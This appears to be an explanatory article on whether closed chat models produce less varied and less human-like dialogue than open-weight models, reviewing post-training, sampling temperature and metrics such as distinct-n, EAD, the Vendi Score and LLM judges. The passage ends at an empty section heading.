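# Do closed chat models write less varied and less natural text than open-weight models?

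## The claim and the kinds of model it compares

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on chat models. Some chat models are closed, which means users can reach them only through the maker's app or programming interface (API). Others are open-weight, which means the maker publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with enough hardware can then download, run and alter the model. Researchers compare the two kinds on diversity, or how much a model's outputs differ from one another, and on naturalness, or how closely those outputs resemble what people would write or say in the same situation.

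Suresh, Wu and colleagues, a research group in Singapore, claimed in *DiaSynth* (2024) that closed chat models write less varied and less human-like text than open-weight ones because their makers train them under tighter restrictions. The group had four models write synthetic dialogues, which are model-written conversations for training other dialogue systems. An open-weight Llama 3 model with only 8 billion parameters (weights) beat OpenAI's closed GPT-4o on some automatic scores.

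Suresh and colleagues called this surprising and hypothesized that GPT-4o's training might leave it more constrained, while Llama 3 "operates with fewer restrictions". A few sentences later they turn this hypothesis into advice, saying that "open-source LLMs are a more suitable choice than closed-source LLMs" for generating human-like data. The only restriction they name is on response formatting. "Restrictions" could also cover safety tuning, the training that teaches a model to refuse or soften harmful content, which would be a different cause with a different remedy. Their experiment compared outputs and scores, so their claim about training is a guess, though a reasonable one.

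### From base model to chat model

Every chat model starts as a base model, which its maker has trained only to continue text. If a base model is given the question "How do I get red wine out of a shirt?", it may answer, or it may add three more laundry questions, because web pages often list similar questions together. The later work of turning a base model into an assistant is called post-training.

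Olmo 3, from the American research institute Ai2, is a good example because Ai2 released a copy of the model from each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter version through these stages. Ai2 trained the base model on about 6 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), then on another 100 billion in a second phase. Post-training had three steps and used far less data.

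The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but now in example answers that it should imitate. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly, Ai2 used about 2.2 million examples. It started from a copy of the base model already fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked-out reasoning traces.

The next stage, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chat model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the model's probabilities before preference tuning. Ai2 used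 DPO with about 260,000 pairs.

Olmo 3 then went through reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum or a piece of code. The model generates an answer, the program scores it, and training makes successful answers more likely. This stage used about 105,000 prompts. RLHF is also reinforcement learning, but its reward is based on a prediction of human approval instead of a check.

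Developers do safety tuning as part of the other three steps, for example by adding example refusals to the SFT data or by marking the harmless answer as the better one of a pair. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026), which describes Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models, shows how hard safety tuning can be to isolate. The team filtered unsafe or toxic outputs from the post-training data, which is a safety measure. They also added data that encourages hedging and refusals, but did so to stop the model inventing facts. A reader who finds a chat model's prose cautious and over-qualified could easily blame safety tuning for a habit that came from accuracy training.

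A chat model's input also includes a chat template and usually a system prompt. The chat template is a set of fixed markers placed around each user and assistant turn before the model receives them. Gemma 4 reserves control tokens for these markers. Its base version finishes with an end-of-text marker, and its chat version finishes with an end-of-turn marker. The system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before the conversation ("You are a patient tutor; keep answers short"). In a consumer app, the company writes the system prompt, so a comparison made through the app tests the model and the company's instructions together.

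### Sampling and temperature

A language model assigns a score to every possible next token. The software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. This draw is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers.

Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score by T before converting the scores to probabilities, so the probability of token i is exp(score_i / T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose the text so far is "How was your" and, for simplicity, only three continuations are possible.

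| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 0.6 | at T = 1 | at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| day | 2 | 82% | 67% | 56% |
| weekend | 1 | 15% | 24% | 29% |
| flight | 0 | 3% | 9% | 15% |

Higher temperatures make unlikely words more frequent. Many systems also apply a cut-off called top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set share and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.95 and T at 0.6, "day" and "weekend" together cover 97% of the probability, so "flight" never appears. Karouzos and colleagues used these two settings and drew 16 answers to each prompt. The recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0, but they ran every model at 0.6 so that differences in settings would not be mistaken for differences between models.

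Training can also reduce variety by changing the scores. If post-training raised the score of "day" from 2 to 5, the model would choose it about 98% of the time at a temperature of 1. A user who cannot see or change the settings could not tell from the outputs alone whether a low temperature or training had reduced the variety.

### Closed and open describe access, not training

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a chat model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was closed for its first twelve days on sale and then became open-weight, a change that required no new training. Moonshot began selling it through its API on 23 October 2026 without releasing the weights (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dates the release of the weights to 4 November.

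*DiaSynth* blurs this further by using the term "open-source". Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves that term for models whose makers also publish the training data and code, as Ai2 does with Olmo. By that definition, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are only open-weight. Open-source models in this stricter sense are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. So outsiders mostly cannot inspect what the phrase "minimal constraints" describes in the training of open models.

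Where makers of open-weight models describe their training, it looks much like that of closed models. Google's Gemma 2 went through SFT and then RLHF, with sets of prompts aimed at safety among other qualities, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). Meta and Alibaba also used SFT and preference tuning for their Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models, and both trained for safety. For Gemma 4, Google set policies against hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous instructions, and trained the models to comply. The Gemma Team report that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini, Google's closed family. This doesn't prove that open-weight models get as much of this training as closed ones. They might get a lighter version, and that weaker form of the claim is the one worth testing.

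Some open-weight models are also partly distilled from closed ones. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Part of the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and a GPT model judged some of its preference pairs. An open-weight model can therefore pick up a closed model's layout and tone, even if its maker didn't intend it to.

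How common distillation is among the leading open-weight models is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of drawing nearly 29 million more (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar charge against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Both accusers compete with the companies they accused. Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that the charges against Alibaba were meant to hold back China's progress and that distillation is common across the industry (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against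 Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

Anthropic adds that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If that is right, distillation could pass on a closed model's formatting without its refusals, which is another reason to treat formatting and safety as separate possible causes.

### Three contrasts that are easy to confuse

When a closed model is compared with an open-weight one, the two nearly always differ in other ways too, most importantly in whether they have had post-training and in how large they are.

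| Contrast | Examples in late 2026 | Compared with | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed or open-weight | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo, GLM 5.3 | Who can download the weights |
| Base or chat | Gemma 4 31B, pre-trained version; Olmo 3 7B base | Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned version; Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Whether the model has had post-training |
| Large or small | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), GLM 5.2 (744 billion) | Qwen3.8-27B (27 billion), Gemma 4 E2B (2.3 billion in effective size) | Number of parameters |

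A model can belong to several rows. GLM 5.2, for example, is a large, open-weight chat model. The models in *DiaSynth* differed in both access and size. GPT-4o was closed and almost certainly much the largest of the four, though OpenAI has never published its size. The open-weight models were small, and *DiaSynth* ran them with each weight compressed to 8 bits. A gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3 could therefore come from access, size, or any of the many other differences between the two companies' models.

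That problem was easier to overlook in 2024, when the open-weight models that researchers without much hardware used were mostly small. It is harder to excuse now, because a fair test of the claim can compare a closed model with an open-weight one of similar ability. On a capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Ergo, which Amazon (2026) had released with open weights two days earlier, 177 days behind.

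Closed and open-weight models are hard to match on size because the makers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts. A larger model is also not necessarily better. The Gemma Team cites Arena leaderboard scores, based on blind votes by human raters, of 1451 for Gemma 4 31B and 1450 for Kimi K2.5 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters.

### Why the answer matters

The claim applies most directly to generating training dialogues, which is the use *DiaSynth* addresses. A developer who needs ten thousand dialogues to train a customer-service bot has to choose a model to write them, and the bot will pick up any sameness in that model's writing. If the claim holds, a small free model is both the better and the cheaper choice.

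The same problem affects user simulators, which are models that play the human in a conversation so that developers can test a chatbot without recruiting people. Real customers ramble, leave out the order number and change their minds. If a simulator always writes in complete, courteous sentences, a chatbot can pass the test and still fail with real customers.

When people write with a chat model's help, their own prose can become less varied. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who wrote with a post-trained model produced less varied content, and people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with ideas that were less distinct from one another. Switching to an open-weight model would help if only closed models had this effect, but if every chat model has it, switching would change the style of the writing without making it more varied.

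There are three competing explanations for what researchers have found. Suresh and colleagues hold that closed models are more constrained than open-weight ones, so an open-weight chat model should write more varied and natural text than a comparable closed one. A second view is that post-training itself narrows any chat model, closed or open-weight, relative to the base model it came from. A third view is that the claim about naturalness should be reversed, because the strongest closed models hold the most human-like conversations.

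## How diversity and naturalness are measured in generated conversations

The three explanations imply different levels of variety and naturalness in a model's text. Researchers measure both properties in many ways, and the measures often give conflicting results. The same model can look repetitive on one measure and varied on another, so the results of comparing closed and open-weight models depend partly on the choice of measure.

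### Where variety can go missing

Generated conversations can be repetitive in three ways. A speaker may keep returning to the same phrases or topics within one dialogue. A model may give nearly the same reply every time it receives the same prompt. Its replies to very different prompts may also share an opening line or a sentence pattern.

Researchers can apply most diversity metrics in any of these places. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, measured variety across prompts, with one output for each of 10,000 inputs per task. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, instead collected many replies to the same conversation. The two approaches can give different results. For example, a customer-service model that answers every refund question with one fixed paragraph and every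 delivery question with another has some variety across prompts but none per prompt. A developer who wants to simulate a thousand customers with the same complaint needs variety per prompt.

Fewer metrics measure variety within a dialogue. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had crowdworkers rate this variety from 1 to 3. Human speakers averaged 2.88, Google's chatbot Meena 2.46, and an older chatbot, Mitsuku, 2.23.

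Answers can also vary in content (what they say) or form (how they say it), and *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) bases its tests on this distinction. If someone asks what they missed in the first twenty minutes of a film, "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" differ only in form, while "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?" also differ in content. Varying the form without changing the content is easy, but changing the content without changing the form is almost impossible.

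### Counting words and phrases

Suppose a model answers the prompt "Tell me a joke" ten times. Seven answers tell the same joke in different words, two tell a second joke in different words, and one tells a third. A person would count three jokes and notice that one appears far more often than the others.

The most widely used diversity metric, distinct-n, works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Later papers credit it to Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, who wanted to stop dialogue models from answering "I don't know" to everything. The formula is

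distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

A score of 1 means that no n-gram repeats. For example, the favourite joke can be worded as "Why did the scarecrow win an award? He was outstanding in his field" or "A scarecrow got a prize for being outstanding in the field". Together the two versions contain 24 words, of which 18 are different, so distinct-1 is 0.75. They contain 22 two-word sequences and share only "outstanding in", so distinct-2 is 21/22, or 0.95. The pair scores close to the maximum on distinct-2 even though both versions tell the same joke.

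Distinct-n also falls as text gets longer, because a long text has to reuse common words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed that the score drops sharply with length even when the words come from a fixed distribution. They proposed Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD), which divides by the number of different words to expect at that length:

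EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

N is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the number of different words expected from C random draws if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. A text of 100,000 words that uses 10,000 different ones has a distinct-1 of 0.10. With a vocabulary of 30,522, random draws would give about 29,400 different words, so the text's EAD is 0.34. The correction makes no visible difference for the two short scarecrow jokes.

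Liu and colleagues tested EAD on ten methods for generating dialogue by comparing its scores with crowdworkers' ratings of sets of 15 replies. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for distinct-1, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. On film subtitles, EAD was only slightly better, at 0.65 compared with 0.62. One weakness of EAD is that it assumes speakers draw words evenly from a vocabulary, which real speakers don't do. On Twitter data, EAD still fell as texts got longer, probably because the site's length limit made people pack more into fewer words.

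*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that two models' answers to the same prompt differed in length by about 1,500 characters on average. An uncorrected distinct-n would therefore make a model that writes short answers look more varied than one that writes long answers. Guo and colleagues avoid this by drawing 40,000 n-grams from each model's output before computing the ratio.

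Another word-level metric, self-BLEU, measures overlap between answers. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares a text with one or more reference texts. As *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation* (2024) describes it, BLEU takes the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the references, for several values of n, and combines these shares with a geometric mean. It limits the credit for repeated words and penalizes very short texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned this into a diversity metric by treating each generated sentence as the text and all the others as its references:

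self-BLEU = average over all i of BLEU(sentence i, all other sentences).

Unlike distinct-n, self-BLEU is higher when text is less diverse. It also rises with the number of sentences in a set, because each sentence has more others to match, so scores are comparable only between sets of equal size. Like distinct-n, it would miss much of the repetition in seven careful rewordings of one joke.

### Comparing meanings

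To compare meanings, researchers usually turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model computes for a text. Texts about related things get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and 1 minus the cosine gives a distance. The mean pairwise distance of n answers is

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × sum over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity).

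Ten answers form 45 pairs. In the joke example, 21 pairs contain only the favourite joke and one contains only the second, so the remaining 23 contain two different jokes. If versions of the same joke have similarity 1 and different jokes have similarity 0, the mean distance is 23/45, or about 0.51.

This average becomes less sensitive as variety grows, as Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, pointed out. In a large sample with two equally common and unrelated jokes, it is about 0.5. With four jokes it is 0.75 and with eight it is 0.875, so each doubling adds less. Their alternative, the Vendi Score, estimates the effective number of different answers. The calculation starts from a table K that holds the similarity of every answer to every other, divides it by n, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarize a table's structure, and here they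 add up to 1. Then

Vendi Score = exp(−sum of λ × ln λ).

Because every similarity is either 1 or 0, the eigenvalues above zero are each joke's share of the answers: 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The sum is 0.80 and the score is 2.23, so the ten answers are about as varied as 2.23 unrelated jokes told equally often. The score is below 3 because the model tells the same joke in seven of the ten answers.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalizes the formula by adding a setting, the order q, that controls how much rare items count. The standard score has order 1. At order 0, every joke counts fully, even a rare one, and the example scores 3. At infinite order, only the most common joke counts, and the score drops to 1/0.7, or 1.43. Low orders are better for finding rare answers, and high orders are better for finding duplicates. Gibberish can score very high at any order, so Friedman and Dieng recommend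 using the Vendi Score alongside a measure of quality.

Stasaski and Hearst's NLI diversity looks for disagreement between answers. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Their metric runs an NLI classifier on every pair of replies in both directions and adds up the results:

NLI diversity = number of contradictions − number of entailments.

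The idea works well for small talk, where "I loved my sister's old clothes" and "I hated wearing them" differ in a way that matters. It works badly for jokes. If the classifier labels two versions of one joke as entailment and two different jokes as neutral, the ten answers score −44, but ten unrelated jokes would score only 0. Contradiction can also be a defect. Karouzos and colleagues found that one chat version of Olmo 3 still gave contradictory answers to value-laden questions, and they could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

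Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, a benchmark for comparing models' variety with people's, count useful alternatives instead. They treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names doesn't count as a new story. For k answers to one prompt,

distinct_k = number of groups of equivalent answers.

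The team uses a classifier to determine whether two answers are equivalent. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers, trained the classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 100, where it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. To score a model, they take its answers in order and compare each with a random member of every existing group of equivalent answers. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.

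For the ten jokes, distinct_10 is 3. This score is easy to interpret but ignores how evenly the answers are spread, so ten answers split four, three and three among three jokes would also score 3. The classifier also misjudges about one answer in five, so a small gap between two models on a few prompts means little. Zhang and colleagues also report a combined score that counts only new answers, weights each by its quality, and gives later answers less weight because a user may have stopped asking.

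### What counts as similar

The joke example assumed that different jokes have a similarity of 0. Real answers to the same prompt almost never do, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which re-examined a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues had argued that chat models converge on the same answers, and part of their evidence was that many pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8. Their baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11.

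Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt but expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original paper scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains under the fairer comparison.

The joke example shows how much this changes a score. The last column below uses 0.7 for the similarity between different jokes.

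| Measure | Different jokes have similarity 0 | Different jokes have similarity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| distinct_10 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Vendi Score | 2.23 | 1.59 |

The answers are identical in both columns, so an embedding score needs a baseline before anyone can call it low. The most useful baseline is a set of answers by people. *NoveltyBench* includes one, but it comes from eight of the paper's own authors. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) used a larger comparison, across 13 languages. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, against 0.657 for answers by two different people. The gap also appeared in all 13 languages with a measure that compares overlapping four-character strings instead of embeddings, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one embedding model.

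The formula applied to the embeddings also matters. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 formulas ranked sets of 10,000 items by diversity. They varied one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half on Wikipedia sentences. Graph Entropy, which computes an entropy from a network of linked texts, averaged 0.88, and the Vendi Score averaged 0.77.

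Su et al. advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. That may be too strong for chat models, because 16 answers to one prompt differ from a large corpus of encyclopedia sentences, and because the measure's performance changed with the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance remains the most common embedding measure, and Guo et al. and Karouzos et al. both use it. A small difference in mean distance shouldn't be treated as conclusive unless another measure shows a difference in the same direction.

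### Scoring naturalness with a language model

Naturalness has no simple count like distinct-n, so researchers often have a language model score the text. *DiaSynth*, by Suresh and colleagues, uses three such metrics: FED, GPTScore and G-Eval.

FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog), from Mehri and Eskenazi, scores a chatbot's reply by how likely various follow-ups to it are. The likelihoods come from DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. For example, if a chatbot says that it spent the weekend repairing an old radio, DialoGPT is given the conversation up to that point and used to compute the likelihood of "That is really interesting!" and of other approving and disapproving follow-ups. The reply's score for interest rises with the likelihood of the approving follow-ups and falls with that of the disapproving ones. FED covers eighteen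 qualities, each with its own set of follow-ups.

GPTScore looks at the probability of the reply itself. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, begin with a prompt that describes the task and the quality of interest, such as a request for a fluent reply to the conversation so far. They then add the text under evaluation and compute how probable a language model finds each of its tokens:

GPTScore = sum over all tokens t of w_t × log p(token t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens).

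The weights w_t are equal. A text scores well if the model gives it a high probability in response to that instruction. If every weight is 1, long replies score worse for their length alone, because each extra token adds the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero. Averaging over the tokens avoids this.

G-Eval, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023, uses a chat model to score text. The prompt gives a task and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The model first writes its own list of evaluation steps, then receives the criterion, the steps and the text, and fills in a score. Because models tend to give the same whole number repeatedly, G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the model puts 10% on a 3, 60% on a 4 and 30% on a 5, the result is 4.2. G-Eval outputs this number without an explanation. In *G-VEval* (2024),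 an adaptation for image captions, the model gives reasons before the score and mostly uses a scale from 0 to 100, which matched human ratings better in early trials.

None of the three directly measures whether people talk this way. FED's eighteen qualities include fluency, coherence and likeability, but not naturalness. GPTScore defines fluency as whether the text is "well-written and grammatical", and much ordinary conversation is neither. For example, "Yeah, no, the, um, the blue one" is a natural answer to a question about cars, but a metric of writing quality can easily give it a low score.

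Mehri and Eskenazi's human ratings also show that scoring one reply at a time can rank a chatbot above people and can miss the qualities that make a conversation work. Crowdworkers rated 124 conversations without knowing whether the speaker they were judging was Meena, Mitsuku or a person. When they rated single replies, Meena beat the humans on every quality, including fluency, and averaged 4.19 out of 5 overall against 3.85 for people. When they rated whole conversations, people scored highest at 4.60, ahead of Meena at 4.11 and Mitsuku at 3.10.

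The ratings of single replies were also close to the maximum, with relevance, appropriateness and fluency each averaging between 2.74 and 2.92 out of 3 for all three speakers. Those chatbots date from 2020 or earlier, and current models make far fewer basic errors, so two current models can both score near the maximum even if one sounds much more human than the other.

### Telling people from machines

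A more direct test is to ask whether a person could have written the conversation. BotChat, a 2023 benchmark, does this with a language model as the judge. It takes the opening lines of existing human dialogues and has a chat model continue each one, playing both speakers. The results then go through two tests:

- UniEval shows the judge one dialogue and asks whether an AI took part. If the judge says yes, it also has to name the first line that an AI wrote. The dialogue passes if the judge takes it for human. (An older metric for summaries and dialogue has the same name but works differently.)
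- GTEval, short for ground-truth evaluation, shows the judge the generated dialogue next to the human original with the same opening. The judge has to say which of them involved an AI. The generated dialogue does well if the judge picks the human one or can't separate them.

DialogueForge, a later project, reports pass rates on both tests. GTEval is harder to pass because the judge has a human version to compare with, but the result depends on the quality of that version. BotChat's human dialogues come from English listening exams for Chinese students. Exam writers produce tidy, purposeful exchanges with complete sentences, so a chat model that writes similar exchanges might do better than one that imitates messy speech.

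A language model used as a judge may also prefer text in its own style. GPTScore builds in this preference because its score is the probability that the judging model assigns to the text, so text like the model's own scores highly. Models that assign ratings directly can show a similar bias. G-Eval reported that GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones, even where human judges preferred the human-written ones. More training on human preferences doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge. Fu and colleagues found that a later GPT-3 model tuned on human feedback was a worse evaluator than an earlier one in most of their settings.

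This bias matters when comparing closed and open-weight models because the judge is often a closed GPT model, and one of the models being compared may be a related GPT model. The bias could also help open-weight models trained on GPT outputs, which make up part of the data Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. Using judges from several companies and checking them against human readers would make the result easier to trust.

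Human judges can also measure naturalness on their own. In the usual design, a participant chats for a few minutes with a hidden partner and then decides whether it was a person. In a stricter version, the participant talks to a person and a model at the same time and has to pick the person. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so if participants pick the model half the time, they can't distinguish it from a person under those conditions. Results depend heavily on the conditions, and a model instructed to use slang and make typing errors may pass even if it would fail with its default settings. These tests measure how human a model can sound on request, which matters for a user simulator but is less informative about the model's ordinary style.

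### Comparing generated text with recorded talk

Researchers can do without a judge if they have a corpus (a large collection) of human conversations. They count the same features in both sets of text and compare the results. Several features of ordinary talk are easy to count or label:

- Turn length: people often answer in a word or two, and their turns vary widely in length.
- Fillers: speakers say "um", "well" and "you know" while they plan what comes next.
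- Repair: speakers correct themselves ("Tuesday, no, Wednesday") or ask about something they didn't catch ("Sorry, which one?").
- Agreement: people hesitate, object and change the subject, so a simulated customer who accepts every suggestion is suspicious.

The spread of each feature matters as much as the average. If human turns range from one word to eighty and every generated turn has about twenty, the average lengths might match even though the conversations look very different. Some metrics therefore compare whole distributions. Guo and colleagues mention MAUVE, which compares the distribution of embeddings in human text with that in generated text.

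Such counts show what is wrong, unlike a single score from a judge. A developer who learns that a model never asks for clarification can change the prompt or the training data. The weakness of these counts is that the results depend on the corpus used for comparison. DailyDialog, a common reference for dialogue research, contains scripted exchanges on everyday topics. OpenSubtitles comes from film subtitles, and DialoGPT was trained on Reddit threads. None of these is spontaneous speech, and even transcripts of real speech may leave out the fillers. A model's text can be close to one corpus and far from another, so anyone who claims it is natural should specify what kind of human conversation it resembles.

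### Where the measures disagree

Tevet and Berant tested diversity metrics on sets of text whose variety they knew. In one test, they changed only the sampling temperature. In the other, crowdworkers wrote five replies with content as different as possible, then picked one and reworded it five times. A good measure of content diversity should separate the varied sets from the reworded ones.

The figures below are rank correlations for replies to Reddit comments. Stasaski and Hearst ran their own metric on the same data, and the figures for it here are from a version that also uses the classifier's confidence.

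| Measure | Tracks temperature | Tracks variety of content |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence-embedding distance | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NLI diversity, with confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Distinct-n follows temperature closely but detects variety of content poorly. In the second test, its scores clustered near the maximum for both kinds of set because the workers had used different words throughout. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of text and has less effect on its content. If that holds for current chat models, raising the temperature could improve a model's distinct-n score without making its content much more varied.

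Human raters judged diversity of content better than all of Tevet and Berant's automatic metrics, with a wider lead on story endings (0.85 against 0.77 for sentence embeddings). NLI diversity later came close to human raters on Reddit replies. In pilot experiments, however, raters gave low diversity ratings to varied but badly written sets, and they struggled with more than ten replies at a time.

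Variety in wording and variety in meaning also diverge in newer models. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on story writing, EAD rose from 0.23 in Olmo 3's base model to 0.80 in its reasoning version, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Whether post-training appears to have made the stories far more or far less varied therefore depends on which metric is reported.

Results can even depend on whether one type of answer is included. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The effective number of comparisons, calculated like the Vendi Score for unrelated items, was 6.23. But 132 answers listed several metaphors, and excluding them lowered the effective number to 1.86. Whether a model that lists five metaphors is more varied than one that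 gives only the river depends on what the user wanted.

Qiu and colleagues give the most detailed account of what embedding similarity misses. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of chat-model answers for overall similarity, then separately for similarity of meaning and form. Both contributed to the overall rating, meaning more than form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.417 with the meaning ratings. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model did better, at 0.606, and so did plain BLEU, at 0.538. Embedding similarity's correlation with the form ratings was 0.140, too weak to distinguish from chance. The best predictor of similar form was whether both answers used lists, at 0.590.

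They then compared 18 models from 2024 to 2026 on 279 open-ended prompts, with at least 30 answers per model and prompt. For each of 25 features they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra),

where D_intra is the average distance between answers from one model, D_inter is the distance between answers from different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random. An N of 1 means that two models' answers are as alike as two answers from the same model. An N of 0 means that they are no more alike than random pairs. Embedding similarity gave 0.905, the highest of all the features. BLEU gave 0.341, the use of headings 0.242 and opening phrases 0.115. The models said similar things but worded them differently, laid them out differently and had their own ways of starting and finishing.

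Trends over time also differed by feature. Among 15 open-weight models from five families, answers from the same model became more alike between 2024 and 2026 on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly, while answers from different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. Embedding distance between models still shrank by 10%, so that measure alone would have shown only convergence. Qiu and colleagues found a similarly mixed pattern when they followed Olmo 3 and another Ai2 model, Tülu 3, through post-training. Distinctive layouts and phrases appeared during supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning then made the two models' answers more similar in meaning, but their use of headings and stock openings continued to diverge.

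These results cover only two closed models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both are small, because 30 answers per prompt from a large one would have cost too much, and Qiu and colleagues warn that larger systems may behave differently. The results still affect how to test the claim in *DiaSynth*, because embedding similarity barely reflects formatting, the one restriction that Suresh and colleagues named. If closed models are more constrained in formatting, the evidence should appear in lists, headings, sentence lengths and opening phrases, and a comparison based on embeddings alone could miss it.

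## The view that closed models are more constrained than open-weight ones

Suresh and colleagues think the small Llama 3 beat GPT-4o on some scores because of how it was trained. They suggest that "minimal constraints on response formatting" let open models write more varied, flexible and human-like dialogue. They don't explain why closed models would be more restricted, though there are plausible reasons.

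### Why a company might restrict its closed model

A closed model often serves a very mixed public through one app. Someone who wants a recipe and someone who wants help with a tax form get the same assistant, so its maker has a reason to settle on one polite house style. The company's name also appears next to every answer, and one offensive answer can end up in the news. A company that releases its weights has less control over how people use them, and other developers put their own names on the products they build with them.

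The best evidence for this argument is that Meta restricted its consumer assistant, Meta AI, more than the model it was built on, Llama 3, which Meta released as a download in April 2024. According to *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024), the company trained the assistant further on answers with the tone it wanted and added filters on users' prompts and the model's answers. On debated policy questions, it aimed for a summary of the main viewpoints instead of a single opinion.

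Makers of open-weight models also have a commercial reason to keep them flexible. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's technical paper on the model family, sets the goal of making Llama 3 "maximally steerable", because other developers will adapt it to their own uses. A developer who needs a model to play a nervous customer or a sarcastic teenager wants one that can drop its default manner. But OpenAI also sells API access to developers with these needs. Restrictions in a consumer app don't necessarily apply to the API, and a research group that needs over a thousand dialogues would normally use the API. These reasons make some difference between closed and open-weight models likely, but we can't infer its size from them.

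### How DiaSynth generates a dialogue

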